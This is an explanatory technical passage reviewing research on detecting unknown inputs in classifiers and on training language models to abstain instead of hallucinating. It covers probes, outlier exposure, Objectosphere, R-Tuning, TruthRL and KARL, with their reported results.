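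All of these methods examine a name in the question. But even when a question contains only familiar terms, such as a request for court cases on privacy, the model may invent the cases in its answer. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi et al., 2025) trains probes to detect invented entities while the model writes.

They first had models write long, detailed answers on many topics, including biographies, legal cases and scientific references. Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, searched the web for each name, date and citation in these answers and marked it as supported or unsupported. The probe then learned to predict the label from the hidden state $h_i$ of each token:

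$$p_i = \sigma(w^\top h_i + b)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. An entity's score is the highest $p_i$ of its tokens. Using the highest value helps because an error often sits in one place. In "born in 2002", for instance, only the last two digits may be wrong.

This probe had an AUROC of 0.87 on long answers by Llama-3.3-70B, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy adapted to long text. Also training a small set of extra weights inside the model raised the probe's AUROC to 0.90. Even then, the probe caught only 72 percent of the hallucinated entities at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10 percent of the supported ones.

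Some of the remaining errors come from the labels. When Obeso and colleagues inserted false details into Wikipedia passages, their labelling procedure found 81 percent of them and wrongly flagged 16 percent of the unchanged details. A person who independently checked 50 entities agreed with 84 percent of the labels.

The probes probably detect more than familiarity with names. They also worked on mathematical problems, which contain no entities in the usual sense, with an AUROC of about 0.87. A probe on one model worked nearly as well when that model read text another model had written. The probe may detect that a claim doesn't fit what the reading model has learned. It cannot have detected the writing model's uncertainty, since it had access only to the reading model's hidden states.

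Obeso and colleagues also tried stopping an answer and replacing it with "I don't know" as soon as any token scored above a threshold. On a set of difficult factual questions, Llama-3.3-70B normally attempted about 80 percent and got fewer than 30 percent of those right. Stopping risky answers raised that accuracy, but a meaningful cut in hallucinations also removed about half of the correct answers. Obeso and colleagues consider that loss too large for practical use.

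### Probes and distance scores

A probe needs examples of unknown inputs. This would be a serious drawback for an image classifier, because no one can list everything that might appear in an image. It matters less for names, because researchers can invent them. But the probe may then learn to detect what the invented names have in common instead of the model's lack of knowledge about them, and the result for spelling alone shows that this is a risk.

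A probe can also learn the wording of the questions, one of the main objections to distance scores. In the earlier Bielik study, a probe trained on one type of entity usually worked well on the other three, with average AUROCs between 0.92 and 0.99. The large drops in performance all involved cities, whose question began with a different word. When Brzezinka used the same question for cities and writers, a probe trained on writers separated famous from invented cities almost perfectly.

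The probes have at least passed some of the controls that the published distance scores lack, since known and invented names of each type appeared in the same sentence. When an English question replaced the Polish one and the names stayed the same, the probes kept 96 to 101 percent of their AUROC. With names they had not seen, they kept 98 to 100 percent for Bielik but only 74 to 93 percent for Gemma-4.

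Brzezinka did not test the Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour scores. The most similar score tested was dispersion, which also makes little use of labels. In the earlier study, where the real names were famous, dispersion reached 0.95 to 1.00 and was almost as good as the probe. In the later study, where most were obscure, it fell to 0.75 for Bielik-11B, while the probe stayed at 0.93. Scores for image classifiers also differed most on closely related unknowns. If the same holds for distance scores in language models, labels will help most with obscure names, where a user is also most likely to need a warning.

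Both kinds of score require access to hidden states, which providers of commercial chatbots generally do not give users. Outsiders can use probes on open models, but with a closed model they have to rely on its answers, for instance by asking the same question several times.

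## Training classifiers on examples of the unknown

Most scores for detecting unfamiliar images use a classifier that has already been trained. Another approach is to train the classifier to be unsure about pictures that belong to none of its classes. No one can collect pictures of everything a classifier might be shown, so this is only useful if training on some unknowns helps it recognize others.

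### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, trained classifiers on two sets of data. One contains the usual labelled examples of the known classes. The other is a large and varied set of outliers, which need no labels because the classifier only has to learn that they fit none of its classes. With $K$ classes, training minimizes

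$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[-\log p_y(x)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'}\left[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log p_i(x')\right]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss for a known example $x$ with label $y$. The second term, the loss for an outlier $x'$, is smallest when the classifier gives every class the same probability, $1/K$ (the uniform distribution). Hendrycks and colleagues set the weight $\lambda$ to 0.5 for images and 1 for text so that accuracy on the known classes would hardly change.

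Suppose a classifier of dogs, frogs and birds gets a picture of a raccoon as an outlier. These probabilities are made up for illustration.

| | Dog | Frog | Bird | Outlier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on outliers | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 2.05 |
| After | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 1.11 |
| Uniform distribution | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.10 |

The slope of the outlier loss with respect to the logit of class $i$ is $p_i - 1/K$. Before training, the slope is 0.57 for "dog", −0.27 for "frog" and −0.29 for "bird", so each training step lowers the "dog" logit and raises the other two. With a confidence threshold of 0.5, the classifier would accept the raccoon as a dog before training and reject it afterwards. Training succeeds only if it also lowers the classifier's confidence on a badger, which was not among the outliers.

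Hendrycks and colleagues took existing classifiers and briefly trained them on outliers also. The outliers were web images from 80 Million Tiny Images for small pictures, and sentences from Wikipedia for text. The table gives the average AUROC of softmax confidence over several sets of unknowns.

| Known classes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ten kinds of animal and vehicle | 0.893 | 0.978 |
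| CIFAR-100, a hundred kinds of object | 0.731 | 0.879 |
| Places365, scenes | 0.665 | 0.906 |
| 20 Newsgroups, discussion topics | 0.827 | 0.977 |
| TREC, types of question | 0.821 | 0.993 |
| SST, positive and negative film reviews | 0.616 | 0.893 |

Some of the improvement carried over to inputs very different from the training outliers. A classifier of house numbers, trained with ordinary photographs as outliers, got better at rejecting emojis. But the gains were smaller than average when the unknowns resembled the known classes. When the CIFAR-100 classifier was tested with CIFAR-10 pictures as unknowns, the AUROC only rose from 0.754 to 0.757. When the scene classifier was tested on 69 new kinds of scene, it rose from 0.615 to 0.631. The text experiments don't test this weakness very well, since most of the unknown texts were of another genre, such as emails or restaurant reviews.

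Hendrycks and colleagues also tried the method on small language models trained on the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text. The added loss pushed the models' next-token probabilities towards uniform on Wikipedia text. A passage's detection score was higher when the model assigned it a lower probability. For a model that predicts whole words, the AUROC for detecting other kinds of text, such as emails and blogs, rose from 0.812 to 0.992.

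### The Entropic Open-Set and Objectosphere losses

Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, proposed nearly the same method as outlier exposure at about the same time. Their Entropic Open-Set loss is $-\log p_y(x)$ for a known example and $-\frac{1}{K}\sum_i \log p_i(x)$ for a "negative", their term for a training example from an unknown class. The second expression is the outlier exposure term with a weight of 1.

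Like softmax itself, this loss depends only on differences between logits. Logits of (0, 0, 0) and (8, 8, 8) both give the lowest possible loss for a negative, although the maximum logit would treat the second picture as well known. The Objectosphere loss removes this freedom by also controlling the length of the feature vector $F(x)$, from which the network computes its logits:

$$J_R(x) = J_E(x) + \lambda \begin{cases} \max(\xi - \lVert F(x)\rVert, 0)^2 & \text{if } x \text{ is known} \\ \lVert F(x)\rVert^2 & \text{if } x \text{ is a negative} \end{cases}$$

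Here $J_E$ is the Entropic Open-Set loss and $\xi$ is a minimum length for the feature vectors of known examples. If $\xi = 50$, a known picture with a feature vector of length 40 adds a penalty of 100, one of length 60 adds nothing, and a negative of length 3 adds 9. Each penalty is multiplied by $\lambda$. Dhamija and colleagues prove that if the last layer adds no constants to the logits, a negative reaches the lowest loss only when its feature vector is zero. Unknown images already tend to have short feature vectors, and the Objectosphere loss increases the difference in length between them and known images.

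They trained a small network on handwritten digits, with Latin letters as negatives, and tested it on Devanagari characters. With ordinary training, the average length was 95 for digits and 32 for Devanagari characters. With the Entropic Open-Set loss, the lengths were 50 and 1.5, and with the Objectosphere loss, they were 77 and 2.2. They also trained a larger network on the CIFAR-10 classes, with half of the broad categories in CIFAR-100 as negatives and the other half as unknowns. The table gives the share of known images that each network classified correctly when the threshold let through 1 percent of the unknowns.

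| Training | Devanagari | Other half of CIFAR-100 | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8% | 23% | 46% |
| Extra class for negatives | 75% | 34% | 48% |
| Entropic Open-Set | 96% | 35% | 43% |
| Objectosphere | 97% | 36% | 51% |

Multiplying the confidence by the length of the feature vector raised the Objectosphere results in the last two columns to 43 and 55 percent. Objectosphere does add two settings to tune, $\lambda$ and $\xi$. *Raman spectroscopy in open world learning settings using the Objectosphere approach* (2021), which applied both losses to identifying amino acids, reports 89 percent fewer inconclusive results with Objectosphere. On the house numbers, however, the Entropic Open-Set loss did slightly worse than ordinary training, so training on some unknowns can make a classifier worse at handling others.

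### Does practice on some unknowns help with others?

The choice of negative examples can matter a lot. Dhamija and colleagues found that a digit classifier trained with letters as negative examples also learned to reject photographs, but one trained with photographs did not learn to reject letters. Photographs look so unlike digits that a network can reject them using a crude cue, such as colour or texture, which doesn't help it reject letters.

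*Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* (Palechor, Bhoumik and Günther, 2022) introduces three tests of this using ordinary photographs. Each has known classes, negative classes that the network sees in training and should reject, and unknown classes that appear only in testing.

| Protocol | Known | Negative | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 116 dog classes | 67 classes of other four-legged animals | 166 classes that are not animals |
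| 2 | 30 classes of hunting dog | 31 other classes of hunting dog | 55 classes of other four-legged animals |
| 3 | 151 mixed classes | 97 mixed classes | 164 mixed classes |

In protocol 1, the unknown classes are very different from the known classes. In protocol 2, they share features such as fur with the known classes, and in protocol 3, the known, negative and unknown classes all contain similar animals, plants and objects. Palechor and colleagues found that training on negatives worked well for new pictures of the negative classes, but much less well for the unknown classes. They concluded that the methods were not ready for real use in protocols 2 and 3.

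*Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues, 2024) repeated the tests with more scores. The table gives AUROCs for ordinary training and for training with the Entropic Open-Set loss (EOS).

| Protocol and training | Negatives, softmax confidence | Unknowns, softmax confidence | Unknowns, maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, ordinary | 0.781 | 0.881 | 0.969 |
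| 1, EOS | 0.993 | 0.966 | 0.979 |
| 2, ordinary | 0.702 | 0.773 | 0.852 |
| 2, EOS | 0.918 | 0.818 | 0.829 |
| 3, ordinary | 0.736 | 0.801 | 0.836 |
| 3, EOS | 0.912 | 0.834 | 0.834 |

With softmax confidence, training on negatives raised the AUROC by about 0.2 for the negative classes, but by only 0.03 to 0.09 for the unknown ones. The gain for unknown classes mostly disappears with the maximum logit. In protocols 2 and 3, switching an ordinary classifier from softmax confidence to the maximum logit would work at least as well as training on negatives.

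Bisgin and colleagues object to judging such systems by AUROC because it ignores whether known images get the right label. The method looks better under stricter measures when the unknown images are very different from the known ones. In protocol 1, with a threshold that accepts one unknown image in a thousand, OpenMax correctly classified 28 percent of known images on an ordinary network and 36 percent on one trained with the Entropic Open-Set loss. In protocol 3, no combination of training and score was clearly best.

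Wang and colleagues attribute outlier exposure's strong results in 2018 to a resemblance between the outliers used in training and the unknowns used in testing. They too found it the best training method on small pictures. On large ones, they tried two sources of outliers, a collection of scenes and the much larger YFCC15M collection of web photographs. For a classifier of bird species tested on similar new species, the AUROC fell from 0.793 with ordinary training to 0.738 with the scenes and 0.703 with YFCC15M. Detection got worse as the outliers got farther from the test unknowns in the network's features. The web pictures used in 2018 apparently resembled many of the test sets, even though they were different pictures.

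In the first version of the OpenOOD benchmark, the outliers for training and the unknowns for testing shared some classes. After Zhang and colleagues separated the classes in their benchmark, outlier exposure still raised the AUROC for near unknowns from 0.803 to 0.883 on CIFAR-100. On a 200-class version of ImageNet, it raised the AUROC for near unknowns only from 0.833 to 0.848 and lowered the AUROC for far unknowns from 0.901 to 0.890. The CIFAR-100 result may still overstate the benefit, because some of its near unknowns come from the same large photo collection as the outliers. *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses a stricter rule, under which a detector tested on near unknowns may train only on far ones, and vice versa.

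The evidence so far suggests that training on outliers helps a classifier recognize unknowns that resemble those outliers, and often unknowns that are much less like the known classes. It helps little with new classes that closely resemble the known ones.

### Generated outliers

Researchers can try to make outliers when suitable ones are hard to find. Hendrycks and colleagues added noise to known pictures, but the classifier memorized the noise pattern and became no better at detecting other outliers. Pictures from a generative network of the time worked slightly better, raising the AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.881 to 0.896. Further training on real outliers raised it to 0.972.

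Later methods generate feature vectors instead of images. As *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) explains, VOS estimates how the features of each known class are distributed and draws outliers from the low-probability edges. Its successor, NPOS, does so without assuming a particular distribution. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, VOS performed about as well on CIFAR-10 as the softmax confidence of an ordinary classifier. On the 200-class ImageNet test, NPOS was better than softmax confidence for far unknowns (0.945 against 0.901) but worse for near ones (0.794 against 0.833).

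Current image generators can produce realistic pictures. Dream-OOD, described in *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025), learns a space of images and class names from the known data, picks improbable points in it, and turns them into photorealistic pictures. *GOOD* (2025) guides a generator to make pictures near the classifier's decision boundary, and *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) uses generated objects to train detectors for traffic scenes. Realistic pictures lack the cue that made the noisy ones poor training examples. But if a generator starts from the known classes, its pictures may not differ from those classes in the same ways that real unknowns will.

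### Choosing outliers, and what they cost

Developers who know which unknowns to expect should train the classifier on examples of them. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant diseases, gives the unknowns their own labelled class and treats the result as a rough upper bound on achievable performance. An extra class may not be the best design, however, because Bisgin and colleagues found that it did worse than the Entropic Open-Set loss in nearly all their tests.

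Without that knowledge, it is better to choose outliers fairly close to the known classes, as the letters and photographs show. Choosing only close ones can also hurt detection. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave difficult outliers more weight, detection improved for the hardest unknowns but got slightly worse for noise. *BootOOD* (2025) argues that even a carefully chosen set may miss the fine distinctions a task needs. *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes how MixOE blends known pictures with outliers to fill this gap. But in Zhang and colleagues' tests on near unknowns for CIFAR-10, MixOE reached only 0.887, against 0.948 for plain outlier exposure.

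Variety seems to matter more than quantity. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with outliers from 10, 30 and 50 other classes. The area under the precision-recall curve, a measure that accounts for how rare the unknowns are, was 0.785 with 10 classes, 0.851 with 30 and 0.853 with 50. Using 50,000 of the 80 million web pictures worked almost as well as drawing on all of them.

The effect on known-class accuracy varies across studies. In Hendrycks and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, the error rate rose from 5.16 to 5.27 percent, but it fell to 4.26 percent when the network saw outliers from the start of training. Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy fell by about half a percentage point. Bisgin and colleagues found that the Entropic Open-Set loss lowered accuracy by one to two points in protocols 2 and 3, where the negatives closely resemble the known classes. They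 attribute the drop partly to giving each negative as much weight as a known example.

Li and colleagues are more critical, reporting a significant loss of accuracy both on ordinary known images and on known objects that look different from the training pictures. A classifier that has learned to be unsure about many kinds of odd inputs may also be unsure about a charcoal drawing of a dog, which it should recognize.

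### What a language model would need

The main difficulty in applying this to language models is deciding what counts as an outlier. A raccoon is unknown to any classifier that has no class for raccoons, but a language model has no such list of what it knows. A minor painter may be unknown to a small model and familiar to a larger one. *AP-OOD* (2026), a detector for text, notes that researchers commonly use C4, a large collection of web pages, as stand-in outliers. This makes sense for a specialized summarizer, but a general language model has probably learned from much the same pages.

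Researchers therefore have to label examples by testing the model itself, as Ferrando and colleagues did. Labels from another model would often be right, since different models mostly lack the same facts, but some would be wrong. Labelling a known painter "unknown" teaches the model to abstain on questions it could answer, while labelling an unknown painter "known" and using a biography as the target answer trains it to state facts it never learned. The labels also go out of date whenever developers train the model on new text.

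The training target has to change too. A uniform distribution over three classes is a reasonable way to express doubt, but a uniform distribution over 100,000 tokens produces gibberish. That didn't matter for the small language models of 2018, which were used only as detectors. A model that answers questions needs a target such as a sentence that declines to answer (used in refusal tuning), or a separate output for the detection score.

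The unknown examples should also differ from the known ones only in whether the model knows them. Hendrycks and colleagues found that text outliers worked much better after being made more similar to the known texts, because otherwise the network could learn an easy cue. The spelling of invented names can be such a cue, so the known and unknown names in the training set need to be matched at least as closely as in Brzezinka's experiments.

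For the same reason, the training set should include real, obscure people and places as well as invented ones. One way to test the result is to use new names of the same type as those in training. This corresponds to the ImageNet test on new pictures of the negative classes, on which the trained networks did very well. A harder test would be to train on unknown athletes and writers, for example, and then ask about unknown villages, court cases and chemical compounds.

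## Training language models to say they do not know

Developers usually teach a language model to abstain by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Each example pairs a question with the reply the model should give, either an answer or an abstention. Developers therefore first need to find out which questions the model can answer.

### Labelling questions by the model's own answers

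The usual procedure has five steps.

1. Take a large set of questions with known answers, such as a trivia collection, and sample several answers to each from the model.
2. Label each question known or unknown to this model, using a cut-off on the share of samples that are correct.
3. Use a correct answer as the target reply for each known question, and an abstention such as "I don't know" for each unknown one.
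4. Fine-tune the model on these questions and replies.
5. Label a set of new questions in the same way, and count the fine-tuned model's correct answers, hallucinations, justified abstentions and over-abstentions.

Suppose a developer samples ten answers to "Where was this person born?" for each of five people. The table uses made-up counts to show how three cut-offs would label them.

| Person | Correct samples | At least 1 of 10 | At least 5 of 10 | All 10 |
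|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie | 10 | known | known | known |
| Emmy Noether | 8 | known | known | unknown |
| A minor nineteenth-century painter | 4 | known | unknown | unknown |
| The mayor of a small village | 1 | known | unknown | unknown |
| A singer who released a first song last month | 0 | unknown | unknown | unknown |

The strictest cut-off trains the model to say it does not know where Noether was born, even though it usually answers correctly. The loosest trains it to name the mayor's birthplace, which it may have got right only by luck.

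With the loosest cut-off, luck matters more when a question has few possible answers. Ten blind guesses at a question with four options have a $1 - 0.75^{10}$, or 94 percent, chance of including a correct answer, so nearly every such question would count as known. Taking more samples makes this worse. For one of its methods, *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) drew 256 samples per question and labelled the question unknown only if all were wrong. If each sample had a one percent chance of being right, the question would still count as known 92 percent of the time.

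### The first methods

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) compared the model's single answer to each question with the correct one. Every training example, even for unknown questions, contained the correct answer, followed by a question asking whether the model was sure and the reply "I am sure" or "I am unsure". After training, the probability of "sure" can contribute to a detection score.

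Another version needs no correct answers for the labelling. It samples ten answers per question and marks as unsure the half of the questions whose answers have the highest entropy. This version was usually better than the original at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. It also did better than an ordinarily fine-tuned model whose confidence came from the agreement among ten answers at test time. On one set of factual questions, average precision, a measure of ranking quality, was 95.4 with the trained confidence and 89.4 with agreement. The trained model also needs less computation, because it doesn't have to generate ten answers to each new question.

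In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (2024), Cheng, Sun and colleagues followed the five steps more closely. They sampled ten answers to each trivia question from Llama 2 7B, a small chat model from Meta, and counted a question as known only if all ten were right. By that standard, 55 percent of the test questions were unknown. The table gives shares of all test questions.

| Method | Correct answers | Justified abstentions | Total |
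|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to abstain when unsure | 37.4% | 29.6% | 66.9% |
| Fine-tuning on answers and abstentions | 28.6% | 46.2% | 74.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then preference training | 39.3% | 38.6% | 77.9% |

The fine-tuned model answered only 6 percent of the questions incorrectly, but it abstained on about 43 percent of those it could have answered correctly. Preference training, which shows the model a better and a worse reply to the same question, recovered many of those answers. For a question the model could answer, the worse reply was the abstention.

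Labels made for one model also worked less well for another. When Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on labels made for two other models, the total fell from 74.8 percent to 69.0 percent with one set and 61.9 percent with the other, and Llama declined to answer more of the questions it knew, 61 and 81 percent of them. Those sets also contained many more abstentions, so the mismatch may not explain the whole effect.

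*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a similar procedure that Meta used for its later Llama 3 models. Llama 3 wrote factual questions about snippets of text, answered each one several times, and judged the answers against the snippet. If the answers were consistently informative but wrong, it wrote a response declining to answer, which Meta used in training. The procedure doesn't need a ready-made set of questions, so it works for any topic with suitable text. Meta's stated principle was that this stage of training should teach the model to "know what it knows" rather than add knowledge.

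### Teaching new facts

One reason for that principle comes from *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024). Fine-tuning data often contains facts that the model did not learn in pre-training, the long first phase of training on general text. The study tested whether teaching a model such facts makes it worse at using what it already knows.

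The researchers used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. For each question, they wrote ten prompts with different worked examples and collected 17 answers per prompt, one by always choosing the most probable token and 16 by random sampling. They labelled a question unknown if all 170 answers were wrong, as they were for 36 percent of questions. They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown questions, pairing every question with its correct answer.

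The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. After five to ten passes over the data, when accuracy on separate questions peaked, it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown examples made almost no difference at that point. After 50 passes it had learned everything, and its accuracy on new questions was lower the more unknown facts the training set contained. A simple equation fitted the results well:

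$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Here $N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ count the training examples of each kind that the model has learned, and $|D|$ is the size of the training set. If half the examples are unknown, learning that half should lower accuracy by about 4 points. In the experiment, accuracy with such a training set fell from 43.0 percent at the best stopping point to 38.8 percent after 50 passes.

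The model also got worse at facts it had known well. After training only on unknown facts, it answered 95.6 percent of the best-known test questions correctly at the best stopping point, but only 55.8 percent after 50 passes through the training data. Accuracy also fell, though by less, on kinds of questions absent from the training data. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are located could harm answers about who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues think the model learns to give answers that its knowledge does not support. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a related finding that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

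Gekhman and colleagues then replaced the answers the model did not know, which made up half of a training set, with "I don't know". At the best stopping point, the model answered 58.7 percent of the test questions and got 61.8 percent of those right. It therefore got 36 percent of all questions right and 22 percent wrong, compared with 43 percent right and 57 percent wrong when trained on the original answers. Longer training also stopped lowering accuracy on the questions it answered, as it had with the original answers.

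They also found that fine-tuning on questions the model answered correctly with only some of the prompts gave better overall accuracy (43.6 percent) than fine-tuning on the best-known questions (40.5 percent). This is a reason to avoid the strictest cut-off, since requiring ten correct answers out of ten would turn many of these useful examples into abstentions.

Gekhman's study tested one model on questions with short answers. Its findings suggest a risk in R-Tuning, which trains a model on correct answers to questions it got wrong. But Zhang and colleagues made only one pass over their R-Tuning data, and most of the harm in Gekhman's experiments came from much longer training.

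### Copying the replies to unfamiliar examples

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied what a model does when it has too little knowledge to answer. They proposed that it falls back on a "blind guess", the single distribution of replies that minimizes the training loss $\mathcal{L}$ over all unfamiliar training examples:

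$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{(x_i, s_i) \in D_{\text{unf}}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

Here $D_{\text{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar examples and $s_i$ is the target reply to question $x_i$. In ordinary fine-tuning, the best blind guess matches the mix of target replies in those examples. If the training data gives the birthplaces of 100 unfamiliar painters and 30 were born in Paris, the best blind guess gives Paris a 30 percent probability. If all 100 target replies are instead "I don't know", the best blind guess is always to abstain.

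Kang and colleagues tested this by changing only the replies to unfamiliar examples. They fine-tuned two copies of Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. In the unfamiliar examples, the answers were spread evenly over A to D for the first copy and were half B and half C for the second. As test questions became less familiar, the first copy's predictions approached an even spread, while the second's approached half B and half C, whatever the correct letter was.

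One experiment on trivia questions compared three ways of labelling the training data. When every training example had the correct answer, the model gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar. When the unfamiliar examples were labelled "I don't know", it abstained more instead. When the same number of "I don't know" labels went to randomly chosen questions, the model's behaviour no longer depended on familiarity. The model therefore learned to abstain on unfamiliar questions only when the "I don't know" labels were on questions it didn't know.

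A single "I don't know" is a poor reply to a request for a biography if the model has learned half of the facts. For long answers, Kang and colleagues used a reward model, a second model that scores replies during training. A reward model can also guess when it cannot check a claim, and high scores for false claims would encourage hallucination. They therefore trained it on replies from the same base model. Those replies are mostly wrong on unfamiliar topics, so the reward model learned to give low scores to claims it could not check. The share of true facts in biographies was 47 percent after ordinary fine-tuning, 53 percent with a standard reward model and 64 percent with theirs.

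### Scoring answers, abstentions and errors

In reinforcement learning, the model generates replies, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more probable, so questions don't need target replies. An abstention can have its own score. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. A blind guess among four options scores $0.25 \times 2 - 0.75 \times 3 = -1.75$ on average. Their model learned to guess on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also scored −3, and to abstain when it scored 0.

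Wei and colleagues used rewards of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. Their training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of replies to the same question. It computes each reply's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the reply's reward, then dividing the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely. The table shows the advantage of one abstention in a group of four replies.

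| Other three replies | Advantage of the abstention |
|---|---|
| Three wrong | +1.73 |
| One correct, two wrong | +0.30 |
| Two correct, one wrong | −0.30 |
| Three correct | −1.73 |

The algorithm encourages abstention when wrong answers outnumber correct ones and discourages it when most answers are correct, so the question needs no separate label. If an abstention and an error both scored −1, all four replies in the first row would have the same reward, and the model would learn nothing from them.

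The next table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B without access to search results, averaged over four sets of factual questions. The R-Tuning row is Wei's version, which replaces the answer with "I don't know" if all 256 samples were wrong.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
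| Reward for correct answers only | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Three-part reward (TruthRL) | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

TruthRL and R-Tuning made the model abstain about equally often, but with TruthRL more of the abstentions were on questions the model would have got wrong. Correct answers dropped more for another model, Qwen2.5 7B, from 22.7 to 18.6 percent.

A higher reward for abstention makes the model more cautious. In a test where the model also received search results, raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 lowered errors from 26.9 to 19.4 percent, while correct answers fell only from 57.7 to 56.6 percent. Raising it to 0.5 lowered errors to 15.8 percent, but correct answers fell to 50.5 percent. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also found that a moderate reward can reduce errors without a severe loss of accuracy, especially in larger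 models.

Some methods also penalize over-abstention directly. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a mixture of answerable questions and questions that lack necessary information, and varied the penalty for abstaining on the answerable ones.

| Penalty | Correct, answerable | Over-abstention | Abstention, unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% |
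| 0 | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% |
| −0.5 | 57.1% | 22.8% | 63.9% |
| −1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% |

Without a penalty, over-abstention nearly doubled. Even with the full penalty, the model that learned to abstain got fewer answerable questions right than a version trained without the unanswerable ones, which got 67.5 percent right. The experiment is only indirect evidence about unknown entities. A math problem with a missing value is unanswerable for every model, so its label doesn't depend on what a particular model has learned.

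### When abstention takes over

The three-part reward can also make a model abstain on almost everything. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this the "abstention trap" in *KARL*. Early in training, many groups contain only errors and abstentions, and abstaining always has a positive advantage in those groups. Once every reply in a group is an abstention, the rewards are equal and learning stops. In their tests on questions people had typed into Google, Llama 3.1 8B's abstention rate rose from 6 to 54 percent with this reward, and its correct answers fell from 38.7 to 34.9 percent. Qwen2.5 7B's abstention rate reached 83 percent, and its correct answers fell from 23.0 to 11.9 percent.

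KARL changes the reward according to whether any reply in a group is correct. If at least one is, correct answers receive +1, and errors and abstentions both receive −1. If none is, abstentions receive +1 and errors −1. Early in training, KARL rewards only correct answers on part of the data, so that the model improves its answers before it learns to abstain often. After training, Llama answered 42.7 percent of questions correctly, answered 16.7 percent incorrectly and abstained on 40.6 percent. It was more accurate than before training, but rewarding only correct answers throughout raised the share of correct answers to 56.3 percent.

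KARL's rule has the same weakness as the loosest cut-off in the labelling example. If each guess has a 10 percent chance of being right, a group of eight contains a correct one 57 percent of the time, and in those cases KARL penalizes abstention. *REIN* (2026) uses the same rule and describes the resulting boundary as an estimate that depends on the current model, the group size and the sampling settings.

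Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, analyse the trap mathematically. Let the model answer with probability $\sigma(v)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $v$ is a number that training adjusts. The effect of the reward on $v$ is proportional to the slope $\sigma'(v) = \sigma(v)(1-\sigma(v))$. This slope is 0.25 if the model answers half of the time and about 0.001 if it answers one time in a thousand. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty, the KL term, for moving away from the original model. One might expect it to pull the model back towards answering, but its slope contains the same factor:

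$$\frac{d}{dv}\,\mathrm{KL} = \sigma'(v)\,(v - v_0)$$

where $v_0$ is the original value of $v$. The pull back therefore fades as the model stops answering. Meanwhile the average reward rises towards zero, because abstaining costs nothing, so the training curve looks like progress.

The proof requires that answering every question would lose points on average, and that questions share some of the parameters that control abstention. Gao's results fit the first condition. Before training, Qwen was wrong about twice as often as it was right, and it ended up abstaining more than Llama. But the proof uses a simplified model and does not cover ordinary language models. Che and colleagues provide direct evidence, reporting that within ten training updates, a model with 1.5 billion parameters stopped answering questions it could still solve.

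They also show that GRPO can cancel the intended effect of a larger penalty for errors. If seven of eight replies are abstentions and one is wrong, the wrong reply has an advantage of $-\sqrt{7}$, or −2.65, whether an error loses 1 point or 4.5, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Their alternative is to train the model to answer every question and state a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1. The model receives a reward of $1 - (Y - c)^2$ for its stated confidence, where $Y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and a separate reward for correct answers. The expected confidence reward is highest when $c$ equals the probability that the answer is right, which links stated confidence to accuracy in a way that is normally missing. Software then withholds answers below a chosen confidence, and developers can change that threshold without retraining the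 model.

### Outlier exposure in another form

Abstention training resembles outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to give every class the same probability when an input belongs to none of them. Both methods add unknown inputs to the training data and give them all the same target output.

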